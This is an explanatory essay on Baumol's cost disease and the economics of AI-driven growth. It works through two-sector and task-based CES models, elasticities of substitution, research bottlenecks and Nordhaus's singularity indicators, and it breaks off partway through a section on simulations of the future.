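# Baumol's cost disease and whether AI can speed up economic growth

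## What is Baumol's cost disease, and why does it matter for AI?

In Baumol's cost disease, activities whose productivity grows slowly become relatively more expensive and take up a larger share of spending, which slows the growth of the whole economy. The American economist William Baumol described it in the 1960s, using live music, teaching and city government as examples. It is now central to a dispute about what happens to growth if artificial intelligence (AI) makes most work very cheap but some work still needs people. Growth could speed up permanently, which economists call a growth effect, or output could rise once and growth then return to its old pace, which they call a level effect.

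Forecasts of economic growth with AI vary widely. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite a prediction of 10 to 15 percent from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and one of 30 percent or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but they think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe three scenarios to 2030, ranging from one in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth to one in which growth reaches 15 percent a year.

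### Baumol's two-sector model

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided economic activity into two kinds. In "technologically progressive" activities, innovation, capital and large-scale production raise output per hour of work year after year. In the other kind, output per hour rises only sporadically. He traced the difference to the role of labour. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't know or care how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting those hours. In teaching, the labour is much of what the pupil gets. People judge schools partly by class size, and few would say a teacher became twice as productive because the class doubled.

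The usual example is a string quartet, though the 1967 paper uses a half-hour horn quintet. New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* quotes a book by Baumol and William Bowen, which says that a live performance of a 45-minute Schubert quartet takes three hours of human work and that nobody has found a way to do it with much less. Musicians nevertheless earn far more than they did in Schubert's day. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol’s Cost Disease* explains that this is because a quartet needs its players as much as a semiconductor company needs its assembly workers, and has to pay enough to keep them.

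Baumol expressed this in two equations. Output in the slow sector is Y₁ = aL₁, and output in the fast sector is Y₂ = bL₂e^(rt), where L₁ and L₂ are the amounts of labour, a and b are constants, t is time and r is the rate at which productivity grows in the fast sector. Baumol ignored all costs except labour. He also assumed that the two sectors pay the same hourly wage, since workers would otherwise move to the better-paid one, and that this wage rises at the rate r.

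The labour cost of one unit of output is the wage divided by output per hour. In the fast sector both grow at the rate r, so the unit cost stays constant. In the slow sector the wage grows but output per hour does not, so the unit cost rises without limit. The ratio of the slow sector's unit cost to the fast sector's is be^(rt)/a. The wage cancels out, so the slow sector's relative cost rises whatever happens to money wages, as long as both sectors pay the same. With r at 2 percent, the relative cost doubles about every 35 years, even if nobody in the slow sector becomes lazier or more wasteful. Baumol used this to explain why reforming mayors could not find the inefficiency behind their growing budgets, because most of the money went on schools, police, hospitals and social services.

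The effect on growth depends on how buyers respond. If they keep dividing their spending between the two sectors in the same proportion, labour stays where it is and the slow sector's output shrinks relative to the fast sector's. Baumol thought that hand-worked furniture and large staffed houses had declined this way, surviving only as luxuries. But buyers may want the two outputs in a fixed ratio, because they will not do without the slow sector's output, want more of it as they grow richer, or have it subsidised by the government. The fast sector then needs fewer workers each year to maintain the ratio, and the rest move to the slow sector. With a constant labour force, total output grows at the rate r/(1 + Ke^(rt)), where K is the initial ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector labour. This rate falls towards zero as the denominator grows.

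US data support much of this. Nordhaus, in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), examined American industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that technologically stagnant industries' prices rose and their real output fell relative to the rest. These industries' share of the economy grew, which tended to lower overall productivity growth. An industry whose productivity grew one percentage point faster had prices that rose about one point more slowly. Its real output grew only about three-quarters of a point faster, so its share of spending shrank. Nordhaus's results also show that the fixed ratio is too strict, since Americans did shift their purchases towards what had become cheaper, though not by enough to keep spending shares constant.

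### Elasticity of substitution

Economists measure that response with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio in which people use two things when their relative price changes by one percent. At σ = 0, they never change the ratio, as with left and right shoes. At σ = 0.5, a one percent fall in the relative price of one good raises its relative quantity by only half a percent, so its share of spending falls. At σ = 1, the price and quantity changes cancel, so spending shares don't change. Above 1, the good that gets cheaper takes a growing share. Here, two things are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

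A CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") is a formula that combines inputs into output with the same σ at all quantities. With two equally weighted inputs it is

Y = [½X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

As σ approaches 0, Y becomes the smaller of the two inputs. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, here the square root of X₁X₂. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that Robert Solow's original growth model used the Cobb–Douglas form for capital and labour, which prevents technology from changing how income is divided between them. The CES form removes that restriction. Economists apply it to goods in a shopping basket, to capital and labour, and to tasks, meaning pieces of work that people, machines or either can do. The value of σ can differ greatly between these uses.

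### Why a booming sector can stop adding to growth

Real GDP growth is the average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by their shares of spending. If software output grows 20 percent in a year and software makes up 10 percent of spending, it adds 2 percentage points to GDP growth. If software's share has dropped to 1 percent, the same growth in output adds 0.2 percentage points.

Coey (2025) applies this to an economy that makes only houses and computer code, with labour as the only input. Under competition, each sector's share of spending then equals its share of the workforce. Moving a worker from code to houses takes as much value from one sector as it adds to the other, so growth in output per worker is the average of productivity growth in the two sectors, weighted by those shares. When σ is below 1, progress in code reduces code's weight in the average.

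An example shows how much σ matters. Suppose that labour is the only input and starts out split equally between two sectors. Productivity in one grows 5 percent a year for 50 years, reaching 11.5 times its starting level, while productivity in the other stays flat. Workers follow buyers' spending. When the fast sector's productivity has risen by a factor of A, output per worker has risen by a factor of [(1 + A^(σ−1))/2]^(1/(σ−1)), or √A when σ = 1. Whatever σ is, growth in output per worker starts at 2.5 percent a year, half the fast sector's rate.

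| σ | Rise in output per worker over 50 years | Fast sector's share of spending in year 50 | Annual growth in year 50 | Limit if the fast sector's productivity became infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.84-fold | 8% | 0.4% | 2-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.4-fold | 23% | 1.1% | 4-fold |
| 1 | 3.4-fold | 50% | 2.5% | none |
| 2 | 6.2-fold | 92% | 4.6% | none |

The row for σ = 0 is Baumol's fixed ratio. Half the workforce began in the slow sector. Once the fast sector needs no workers, everyone can make the slow good, so the limit is a doubling of its supply. At σ = 0.5, buyers can partly replace the slow good with the abundant fast one, which doubles the limit again.

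When σ is below 1, there is always a limit, but it can be high. At σ = 0.9, the limit in this example is 1,024-fold, and the rise over 50 years is 3.1-fold, close to the 3.4-fold rise at σ = 1. An economy could follow such a path for generations before anyone noticed the limit. The argument for a tight bottleneck therefore depends on either a σ well below 1 or a large share of spending on whatever fails to improve.

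### What slow growth leaves out

Low growth of this kind differs from ordinary stagnation. Coey compares it to the history of lighting, which the economist Diane Coyle also discusses in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). The labour needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours in the mid-nineteenth century to under half a second by the end of the twentieth. Electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of British GDP. Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to shrink in the same way if AI succeeds, with human relationships and trust making up more of what people pay for.

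Some of the paradox comes from the way economists add up output. Soft Machines' *A toy model of Baumol’s cost disease* describes an economy in which people end up with twice as many services and unlimited goods, yet total real value rises for a while, falls, and finishes where it began. The fall comes from the choice of price index. Output rises throughout in both sectors, so an average of their growth rates weighted by spending can slow to zero but cannot turn negative. If economists instead valued everything at the starting year's prices, Coey notes, the growing output of code would keep its old high price, and growth need not slow at all.

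In the worked example, the ceiling is a real limit on living standards, not a result of GDP missing the gains. With a CES function, the spending-weighted index measures living standards correctly, and a person at σ = 0.5 with an infinite supply of the fast good is exactly as well off as one with four times the original income. Welfare can rise far more than measured GDP only under other conditions, such as when tastes change as people get richer or when statisticians fail to count new and better products.

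### From two sectors to AI

Economists apply Baumol's model to AI by replacing its two sectors with tasks. Tasks that AI can do become the fast sector, and tasks that still need people become the slow one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model tasks that substitute poorly for one another (σ below 1) and conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". An essential task is a bottleneck, or weak link, if its scarcity limits total output however abundant everything else becomes. Charles Jones, one of the three, gives computing as a precedent in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He observes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because someone must still decide what to compute.

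More generally than in the worked example, if the tasks that become free initially make up a share s of spending, output can rise by at most a factor of (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)) when σ is below 1. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), so free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2 percent at σ = 0 and 4 percent at σ = 0.5. For tasks that make up 90 percent of spending, the limit is 10-fold at σ = 0 and 100-fold at σ = 0.5, so most of the gain comes late, when there is little left that machines cannot do.

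A level effect can look like a lasting acceleration while it is under way. Moll and Imas point out that if income doubles over 15 years, it grows 4.7 percent a year, more than twice the American average. If it quadruples over the same period, it grows nearly 10 percent a year. An economy heading for a ceiling could grow that fast for over a decade, so a burst of fast growth would not by itself show whether the ceiling exists.

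Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to how seriously each side takes weak links. Baumol thought the nature of the work set the line between fast and slow activities, though he allowed that it was a matter of degree and that recordings and broadcasts had become close substitutes for live performance. Automation bears on the disagreement over forecasts because it moves that line. Each task that passes from people to machines moves from the slow sector to the fast one, and the limit on output rises as s does. If s reached 1, no slow sector would remain to limit output.

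## What happens to growth while some tasks still need people?

### A model of partial automation

Aghion and colleagues describe the economy's output as a CES combination of a continuous range of tasks, with σ below 1. Machines do a fraction β of the tasks and people do the rest. One unit of capital produces one unit of a machine task, and one unit of labour produces one unit of a human task. If the capital stock K and the workforce L are each spread evenly, every machine task gets K/β units of capital and every human task gets L/(1 − β) units of labour. Output is then

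Y = A[β(K/β)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where A is a level of productivity common to all tasks. The printed chapter has a sign the wrong way round in the condition that puts σ below 1. Charles Jones has posted an annotated copy that corrects this and other mistakes, and it thanks the economist Philip Trammell for finding various errors.

In this model, the share of income that goes to owners of capital equals the machine tasks' share of GDP. The ratio of capital's share to labour's share is

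(β/(1 − β))^(1/σ) × (K/L)^(−(1−σ)/σ).

Automation and capital accumulation have opposite effects on capital's share, and Aghion and colleagues call this a race. Automating more tasks raises β and with it capital's share. But as capital accumulates, machine output gets cheaper, and with σ below 1 capital's share falls, as the fast sector's share does in Baumol's model.

At σ = 0.5, the production function simplifies to Y = A/[β²/K + (1 − β)²/L]. Suppose A and L are 1, K is 3 and machines do half the tasks (β = 0.5). Output is 3, and capital earns 25 percent of income. If the capital stock doubles and β stays the same, output rises only to 3.4 and capital's share falls to 14 percent. If β also rises to 0.59, output rises to 4.4 and capital's share returns to 25 percent. Aghion and colleagues say economists don't know enough about what drives automation to predict whether its effect will outweigh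 that of capital growth, so they try out different paths for β.

In the model, when σ is below 1, automation affects output in the same way as having more workers and fewer machines. People concentrate on fewer tasks, so each human task gets more labour, while the same capital stock has to cover more tasks. Automation therefore raises output only if there is more capital per automated task than labour per human task. Otherwise, it shifts work from the more plentiful input to the scarcer one.

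### One round of automation and a steady stream

Output in this model cannot exceed A × L × (1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ)), however much capital accumulates, because the human tasks limit it. If machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, this ceiling rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1−σ)), which is 2.7 at σ = 0.3 and 4 at σ = 0.5. Growth speeds up while the economy adjusts, but if automation then stops and nothing else improves, growth stops too. A single round of automation therefore raises the level of output, possibly by a large amount, but not its long-run growth rate.

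If automation continues, with machines taking over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year, the ceiling rises by x/(1 − σ) a year, and output per worker can rise at the same rate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the same term in a more general model, in which people and machines have a different productivity at each task. They estimate an automation rate of 1.7 percent a year for American private business since 1950. With σ = 0.3, that rate gives growth of 2.4 percent a year, and a rate of 10 percent gives 14 percent.

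In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, this process produces growth of about 2 percent a year. Capital's share of income starts at zero, rises to about a third and stays there. The fraction of tasks that people do shrinks toward zero, but people still earn about two-thirds of all income because their tasks remain essential and expensive.

This result holds only if there is enough capital. Suppose that A is 1, the economy invests 20 percent of its output and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. Even if machines did nearly everything, a unit of capital would produce at most one unit of output a year, so the capital stock could grow by at most 15 percent a year. An automation rate of 10 percent only just fits within that limit. At that rate, capital's long-run share of income would be 92 percent, compared with 10 percent at an automation rate of 1.7 percent. If automation went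 much faster, investment would limit growth, rather than the tasks that still need people.

The formula also leaves out all other technical change. If people become more productive at their remaining tasks, or if A rises, that growth comes on top of x/(1 − σ). Growth can accelerate even when capital's share stays constant. In another simulation by Aghion and colleagues, A grows by 2 percent a year and automation proceeds at just the pace that keeps capital's share constant. The automation rate has to keep rising, and GDP growth accelerates for 150 years.

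Growth from automation lasts only as long as there are more tasks to automate. If machines take over the remaining human tasks at a rate of 10 percent a year, people are left with 5 percent of the original tasks after 30 years and less than 1 percent after 50. Jones and Tonetti consider what happens if machines can never do the last 5 percent. Growth then eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Their examples of work that people may keep for at least several decades include running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

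Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti's model applies new ideas to all tasks at once, whereas innovators would have strong incentives to work on the bottlenecks. As other things became cheap, the remaining human tasks would take up most spending, and automating one of them would become very profitable. This could raise the automation rate just as the human tasks were running out. However, Jones and Tonetti also assume that machines have the smallest advantage at the last tasks to be automated, so higher spending on research might only offset the greater difficulty. Coey also suggests adding AI "digital workers" to the model as a separate kind of labour that companies could increase by investing. This would ease the shortage of human labour, but only in tasks that digital workers can do.

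### Free software and free cognitive labour

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which is about 2 percent of GDP, and to cognitive labour, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. For cognitive labour, s is one-third, because workers receive about two-thirds of GDP and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for cognitive work.

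The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed. That may be reasonable in the short run, since a programmer cannot become an electrician overnight. But if machines did all cognitive work for nothing, the people who used to do it would be available for other work. At the opposite extreme is an economy with a single input that can move freely between tasks. The remaining tasks would then receive 1/(1 − s) times as much of that input as before, and output would rise by the factor given earlier for tasks that become free,

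(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)).

The last column of the table applies this to the same two cases, a calculation that Jones and Tonetti do not make.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ | Rise in output if other tasks' output is fixed | Rise in output if all freed resources move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 0.3 | 1.009-fold | 1.029-fold |
| Software (s = 2%) | 0.5 | 1.020-fold | 1.041-fold |
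| Software (s = 2%) | 0.75 | 1.062-fold | 1.084-fold |
| Cognitive labour (s = 1/3) | 0.3 | 1.19-fold | 1.78-fold |
| Cognitive labour (s = 1/3) | 0.5 | 1.50-fold | 2.25-fold |
| Cognitive labour (s = 1/3) | 0.75 | 3.38-fold | 5.06-fold |

For cognitive labour at σ = 0.3, Jones and Tonetti report a gain of 18 percent, although their formula gives 19 percent. They consider this small, given that it comes from infinite productivity in a third of the economy. If the freed resources can move, the gain is 78 percent. Spread over ten years, the smaller gain would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth and the larger one about 6 points. For software, whether resources can move matters much less in absolute terms, because there are few to free.

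Investment could increase the gain further. Suppose all cognitive workers move to physical work and are as productive there as existing workers, and the capital stock eventually grows in proportion to output. Capital is then no longer scarce in the long run, so the gain depends on the share of labour costs that becomes free, which is one-half, rather than the share of all costs. At σ = 0.3, output would rise by a factor of 2^(1/0.7), or 2.7. This is still a level effect, but far larger than 19 percent.

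Moving resources to the remaining tasks matters most when nearly all other tasks become free. If the remaining tasks account for 5 percent of costs and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, total output rises 3.6-fold when the output of those tasks is fixed and 72-fold when all other resources can move to them. Charles Jones concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

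### Bottlenecks in research

Long-run growth depends on new ideas, and research is also made up of tasks. Aghion and colleagues combine research tasks using the same CES formula, then multiply the result by A^φ to get the yearly addition to knowledge. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. When φ is below 1, knowledge can grow at a constant rate only if research effort keeps increasing.

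When σ is below 1, one round of research automation again concentrates the same researchers on fewer tasks. If φ is below 1, this temporarily speeds up discovery and permanently raises the level of knowledge, but it does not change the long-run growth rate. If φ equals 1, even one round permanently raises the growth rate.

With continuing automation, enough research capital and φ below 1, knowledge grows in the long run at a rate of

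[x/(1 − σ) + n]/(1 − φ),

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Jones and Tonetti take a value of −2 for φ from earlier work on whether ideas are getting harder to find. With that value, a constant number of researchers and σ = 0.3, automating 10 percent of the remaining research tasks each year gives growth of 4.8 percent a year. An automation rate of 1.7 percent gives 0.8 percent. The formula used for goods gave 14 and 2.4 percent, so the growing difficulty of finding ideas cuts the effect by two-thirds.

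*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models a research team in a single laboratory or field that divides a fixed budget between machines and people to make the fastest progress. The team can move money away from tasks that become cheap, so the results correspond to the last column of the table above. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If all these non-labour tasks became infinitely productive, progress at σ = 0.5 would be 2.25 times as fast. But much of the money pays for buildings, materials and instruments such as telescopes and particle accelerators. If AI could perform only half of the non-labour tasks, infinite machine intelligence would make progress only 1.44 times as fast.

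Taking over human research tasks matters much more. If infinitely productive machines also did a quarter of the tasks that researchers now do, progress would be 4 times as fast. If they did 90 percent, it would be 225 times as fast. For progress to be ten times as fast, machines would have to take over at least about half of the human tasks, even if they were infinitely productive. If they took over 80 percent, they would need to be only about ten times as productive as research machines are now.

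Benjamin Jones applies this to Dario Amodei's idea of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which millions of copies of a brilliant AI work much faster than people. At σ = 0.5, these copies could not speed up a field tenfold if more than half of its human research tasks had to be done outside a computer. Jones expects the limits to be much looser in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is cognitive, than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up much of the effort.

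Jones takes σ = 0.5 from a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated about that value for the median scientific or technological field. The study measured how well members of a research team substitute for one another, so it is only indirect evidence about people and machines. Jones also points out that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that pace. Such examples make a high σ hard to believe, although they come from tools that took over narrow parts of research.

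These multiples describe the initial acceleration. If φ is below 1, growth slows again as discoveries become harder to make. Benjamin Jones also points out a "double bottleneck", because Baumol's cost disease in the wider economy limits the gains from faster research in some industries. If all industries started with the same productivity growth rate, and that rate rose tenfold in industries that make up a third of spending but stayed the same elsewhere, overall growth would at first be four times as fast. With σ below 1, the fast industries' share of spending would then shrink and overall growth would slow.

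### Explosive growth without complete automation

At σ = 1, by contrast, one round of automation permanently raises the growth rate. The production function for goods is then Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where α is the share of tasks that machines do. If A grows at a rate g, output per worker grows at g/(1 − α) in the long run, because higher output allows more investment in capital, which raises output again. With g at 1 percent, increasing α from one-third to one-half raises growth from 1.5 to 2 percent a year.

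Automating research adds another feedback loop, since more ideas raise output, higher output pays for more research machines, and those machines produce more ideas. Aghion and colleagues show that this can lead to infinite output in finite time, which they call a singularity, even while people still do some tasks. With the production function above, and κ as the share of research tasks that machines do, the condition is

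κ > (1 − α)(1 − φ).

If α and φ are both one-half, machines need to do only a little over a quarter of research tasks. If φ is −2 and machines do the same share of tasks in production and research, that share must exceed three-quarters. The last step of the printed proof is wrong, as acknowledged in the annotated copy, but Trammell supplied a correct proof of the result.

The feedback works at σ = 1 because capital's share of income stays constant as capital grows. If that share is one-half, another 1 percent of capital always raises output by about half a percent. At σ = 0.5, the effect fades. If capital starts with half of income and then grows 100-fold while the workforce and the set of automated tasks stay the same, its share falls to about 1 percent, and another 1 percent of capital raises output by only about 0.01 percent. The same happens in research, where progress comes to depend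 on the tasks that people still do. The feedback loops therefore cannot produce explosive growth if σ is below 1 and the set of human tasks is fixed.

Aghion and colleagues find that if σ were above 1, growth would explode under fairly general conditions even without further automation, because capital alone could sustain research. They give this as one reason to think σ is below 1.

Explosive growth is easier to reach if the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking. Jones and Tonetti examine an intermediate case in which that share approaches zero but never reaches it. Growth explodes in some of their examples and stays finite in others, depending on whether automation speeds up enough as ideas accumulate. The formula for growth is x/(1 − σ), where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At σ = 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year would require an x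 of about 21 percent, which would halve the number of human tasks about every three years. Capital would also have to grow fast enough to keep up.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine two kinds of feedback in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Advances in one research sector speed up research in others, and higher output raises research spending. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, along with 5 percent automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

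## How easily do tasks substitute for one another, and what does the record suggest?

The effect of partial automation on growth depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution, but economists use that symbol for at least three different things. It can measure substitution between tasks, such as cooking and washing up in a restaurant, where σ is low because extra washing up cannot make up for less cooking. It can also measure substitution between capital and labour within one task. For example, a dishwashing machine and a kitchen porter can replace each other almost completely. Finally, it can measure substitution between consumer goods, such as a restaurant meal and a cinema ticket, which depends on people's tastes.

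Models of automation depend on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is the hardest elasticity to measure because statistical agencies do not record the price and quantity of each task. Economists mostly infer it from data on capital and labour, and from how spending changed as some things became cheaper.

### Capital and labour

Jones and Tonetti cite three sets of estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Gechert and colleagues (2022), who combined the results of many earlier studies, argue for a mean of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimate values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Young (2025) finds about 0.4 to 0.5.

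Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as an upper bound on σ between tasks. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, companies can shift from tasks that people do towards tasks that machines do, as far as σ between tasks allows. They can also automate tasks that people used to do. Data on capital and labour reflect both responses, so the elasticity estimated from them should be higher than σ between tasks.

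On this basis, Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 for tasks, but an upper bound of 0.7 allows much higher values. With enough capital, an automation rate of 10 percent would give annual growth of 14 percent at σ = 0.3, 20 percent at 0.5 and 33 percent at 0.7. The estimates are all below 1, but they do not establish how tight the bottleneck is.

The elasticity between labour and AI may also change as AI spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026) models firms that must pay a fixed cost to train an AI system and a further cost each time they use it. Applied to computer vision, the model projects that 23 percent of American firms, accounting for 60 percent of employment, will have automated by 2035. The elasticity between labour and AI starts above 1 and ends below 1, so labour's share of income falls and then recovers. This is compatible with a low σ between tasks, because while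 many firms are switching, AI can look like a good substitute for labour in general even though it has replaced people only at particular tasks.

### Computers' share of income

Computing has become cheaper faster than almost anything else. The number of transistors on a chip rose 50 million-fold over roughly the half-century in which information technology spread. If computers were good substitutes for other inputs, they should have taken a growing share of income. Jones and Tonetti report that information technology's share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. They regard the falling share as what an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1 would produce.

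The size of the fall alone does not point to a σ near 0.3. Suppose computing became 99 percent cheaper relative to other inputs after 2000, and no new tasks passed to computers. The fall in their share from 4.3 to 3.0 percent would then imply a σ of about 0.92. At σ = 0.3, the share would have fallen to about 0.2 percent. But many tasks did pass to computers, which pushed their share up, so under the same price assumption the true σ should be lower than 0.92. How much lower depends on how many tasks moved, which nobody has measured well.

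### Consumer goods

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for the same pattern in household spending by comparing changes in spending with changes in price across 89 categories of American consumption. Between 1929 and 2012, spending tended to shift towards whatever became relatively more expensive, as it does when σ is below 1. The result varied between categories and periods, and it rests on the assumption that prices moved because of technology rather than demand.

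In Nordhaus's earlier study of industries, a one-point fall in price went with a rise of about three-quarters of a point in output, which suggests an elasticity of roughly 0.75. Buyers may therefore replace one good with another more readily than producers can replace one task with another. An elasticity for consumer goods cannot simply be used as the value of σ between tasks.

Coey objects to treating any of these values as fixed. When something stays expensive, inventors have a strong incentive to find a substitute for it, as they did for live music. Nordhaus's data cover the arrival of television and the internet, and spending still moved towards whatever became more expensive, so past inventions did not overturn the pattern. AI could produce substitutes faster than earlier technologies did. Coey accepts that substitution has limits, since code can hardly replace a house, and a machine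 cannot satisfy someone who specifically wants a human performer.

### Nordhaus's test for a singularity

Nordhaus used these elasticities to ask whether information technology was about to make growth accelerate without limit, which he called an economic singularity. He argued that cheap computing alone could not cause one, because consumers "cannot eat the electronic output" of their phones and producers also need labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how well information substitutes for everything else.

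If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between consumer goods is above 1, overall growth rises towards the growth rate of the fast sector, but stays finite. Nordhaus called this "Baumol's cost euphoria". Unlimited acceleration requires a σ above 1 between capital and labour in production, where companies can replace labour with capital that keeps improving and that they can keep accumulating.

When the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour is above 1, capital's share of income rises as capital grows. Suppose capital starts with 35 percent of income and the ratio of capital to labour, each adjusted for productivity, rises tenfold while the production function stays the same. Capital's share then rises to 46 percent if σ is 1.25, but falls to 5 percent if σ is 0.5. When the share rises, each further improvement in capital adds more to output than the last. According to the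 economist Robin Hanson's post *Failed Singularity Model* on the blog Overcoming Bias, growth therefore accelerates in Nordhaus's simulation even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

The version Nordhaus published in 2021 proposed six indicators of an approaching singularity. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of them within a wider set of 12 series. For each series, the lab estimates a range of likely values from data up to 2019, centred on the trend's level in 2010. It rates a recent value at or above the 80th percentile of that range as "mild" evidence of a transformation, and one at or above the 95th as "strong" evidence. The table compares Nordhaus's results with the lab's ratings for five of his indicators.

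| Indicator | Nordhaus's result | Stanford lab's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | No | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | No, it was slowing | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing faster than output | No | Not tracked |
| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Yes, but slowly | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |

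The sixth indicator is growth in productivity that official statistics miss, for which the lab has no regular estimates. Nordhaus also found that investment goods were not becoming cheaper relative to wages at an accelerating rate. The two indicators that did point towards a singularity implied that it was a century or more away. Information assets such as software made up only 6 or 7 percent of the capital stock, according to Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

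Some of these indicators are weaker evidence than they look. Automation can raise capital's share of income even when σ is below 1, so a rising share does not show that σ is above 1. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because its expected direction is unclear. If machines become far more productive, each unit of capital yields more output and the ratio falls. The lab gives capital's share a "strong" rating, but it compares the share with its 2010 level, so a share that simply keeps rising as it did before modern AI can eventually earn that rating. The lab notes that capital's share is continuing its historical trend. Overall, it finds "no decisive evidence of transformation".

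More recent official data show the same combination of ordinary productivity growth and a shrinking share of income for workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, a rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. The International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in that quarter. That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure excludes self-employed people's earnings, so it understates labour's full share.

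### What automation contributed in the past

Jones and Tonetti use the historical record to estimate how much automation has contributed to growth. They start from total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain. It grew by 1.2 percent a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023.

Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far companies had automated each one at different dates. In their estimates, the automated share for private business rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which gives the automation rate of 1.7 percent a year. They also assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks that stay with people. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such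 as complex calculation, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

The calculation then has three steps:

- The productivity of labour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year.
- At σ = 0.3, automation accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points of this. That leaves at most about −0.1 percent a year for everything else, including people getting better at their own tasks.
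- For total productivity to have grown by 1.2 percent all the same, machines must have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

In this framework, a company replaces a worker when a machine becomes just as cheap, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gains come later, as the machine keeps improving.

Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had improved at the same pace but taken over no new tasks after 1950. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of reaching 42 percent. At least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared, according to the March 2026 draft; the January 2026 draft put the loss at "essentially all". The loss is smaller in other sectors, ranging from 20 percent in computers to 57 percent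 in motor vehicles, partly because most of those calculations don't freeze automation until 1987.

This exercise assumes a value for σ and does not test it. At σ = 0.1, the loss in private business falls to 57 percent. At σ = 0.5, it rises to 134 percent, because all other sources of productivity would have had to shrink by at least 0.9 percent a year. That is hard to believe, which suggests that σ is lower than 0.5 or that automation was slower than ChatGPT estimated.

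The result depends even more on the automation rate. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In that case, even if capital's share had fallen from 42 percent to zero, the method could establish a loss of only about 0.04 of the 1.2 points of annual growth. In January, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. In March they still planned to repeat the queries many times to measure how much the answers vary.

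### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add feedback between research and output to the model and let new ideas speed up automation. They keep σ at 0.3 and consider two rates of improvement.

In the first simulation, AI continues past patterns, and machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth had stayed constant. The results are almost the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3 percent of them.

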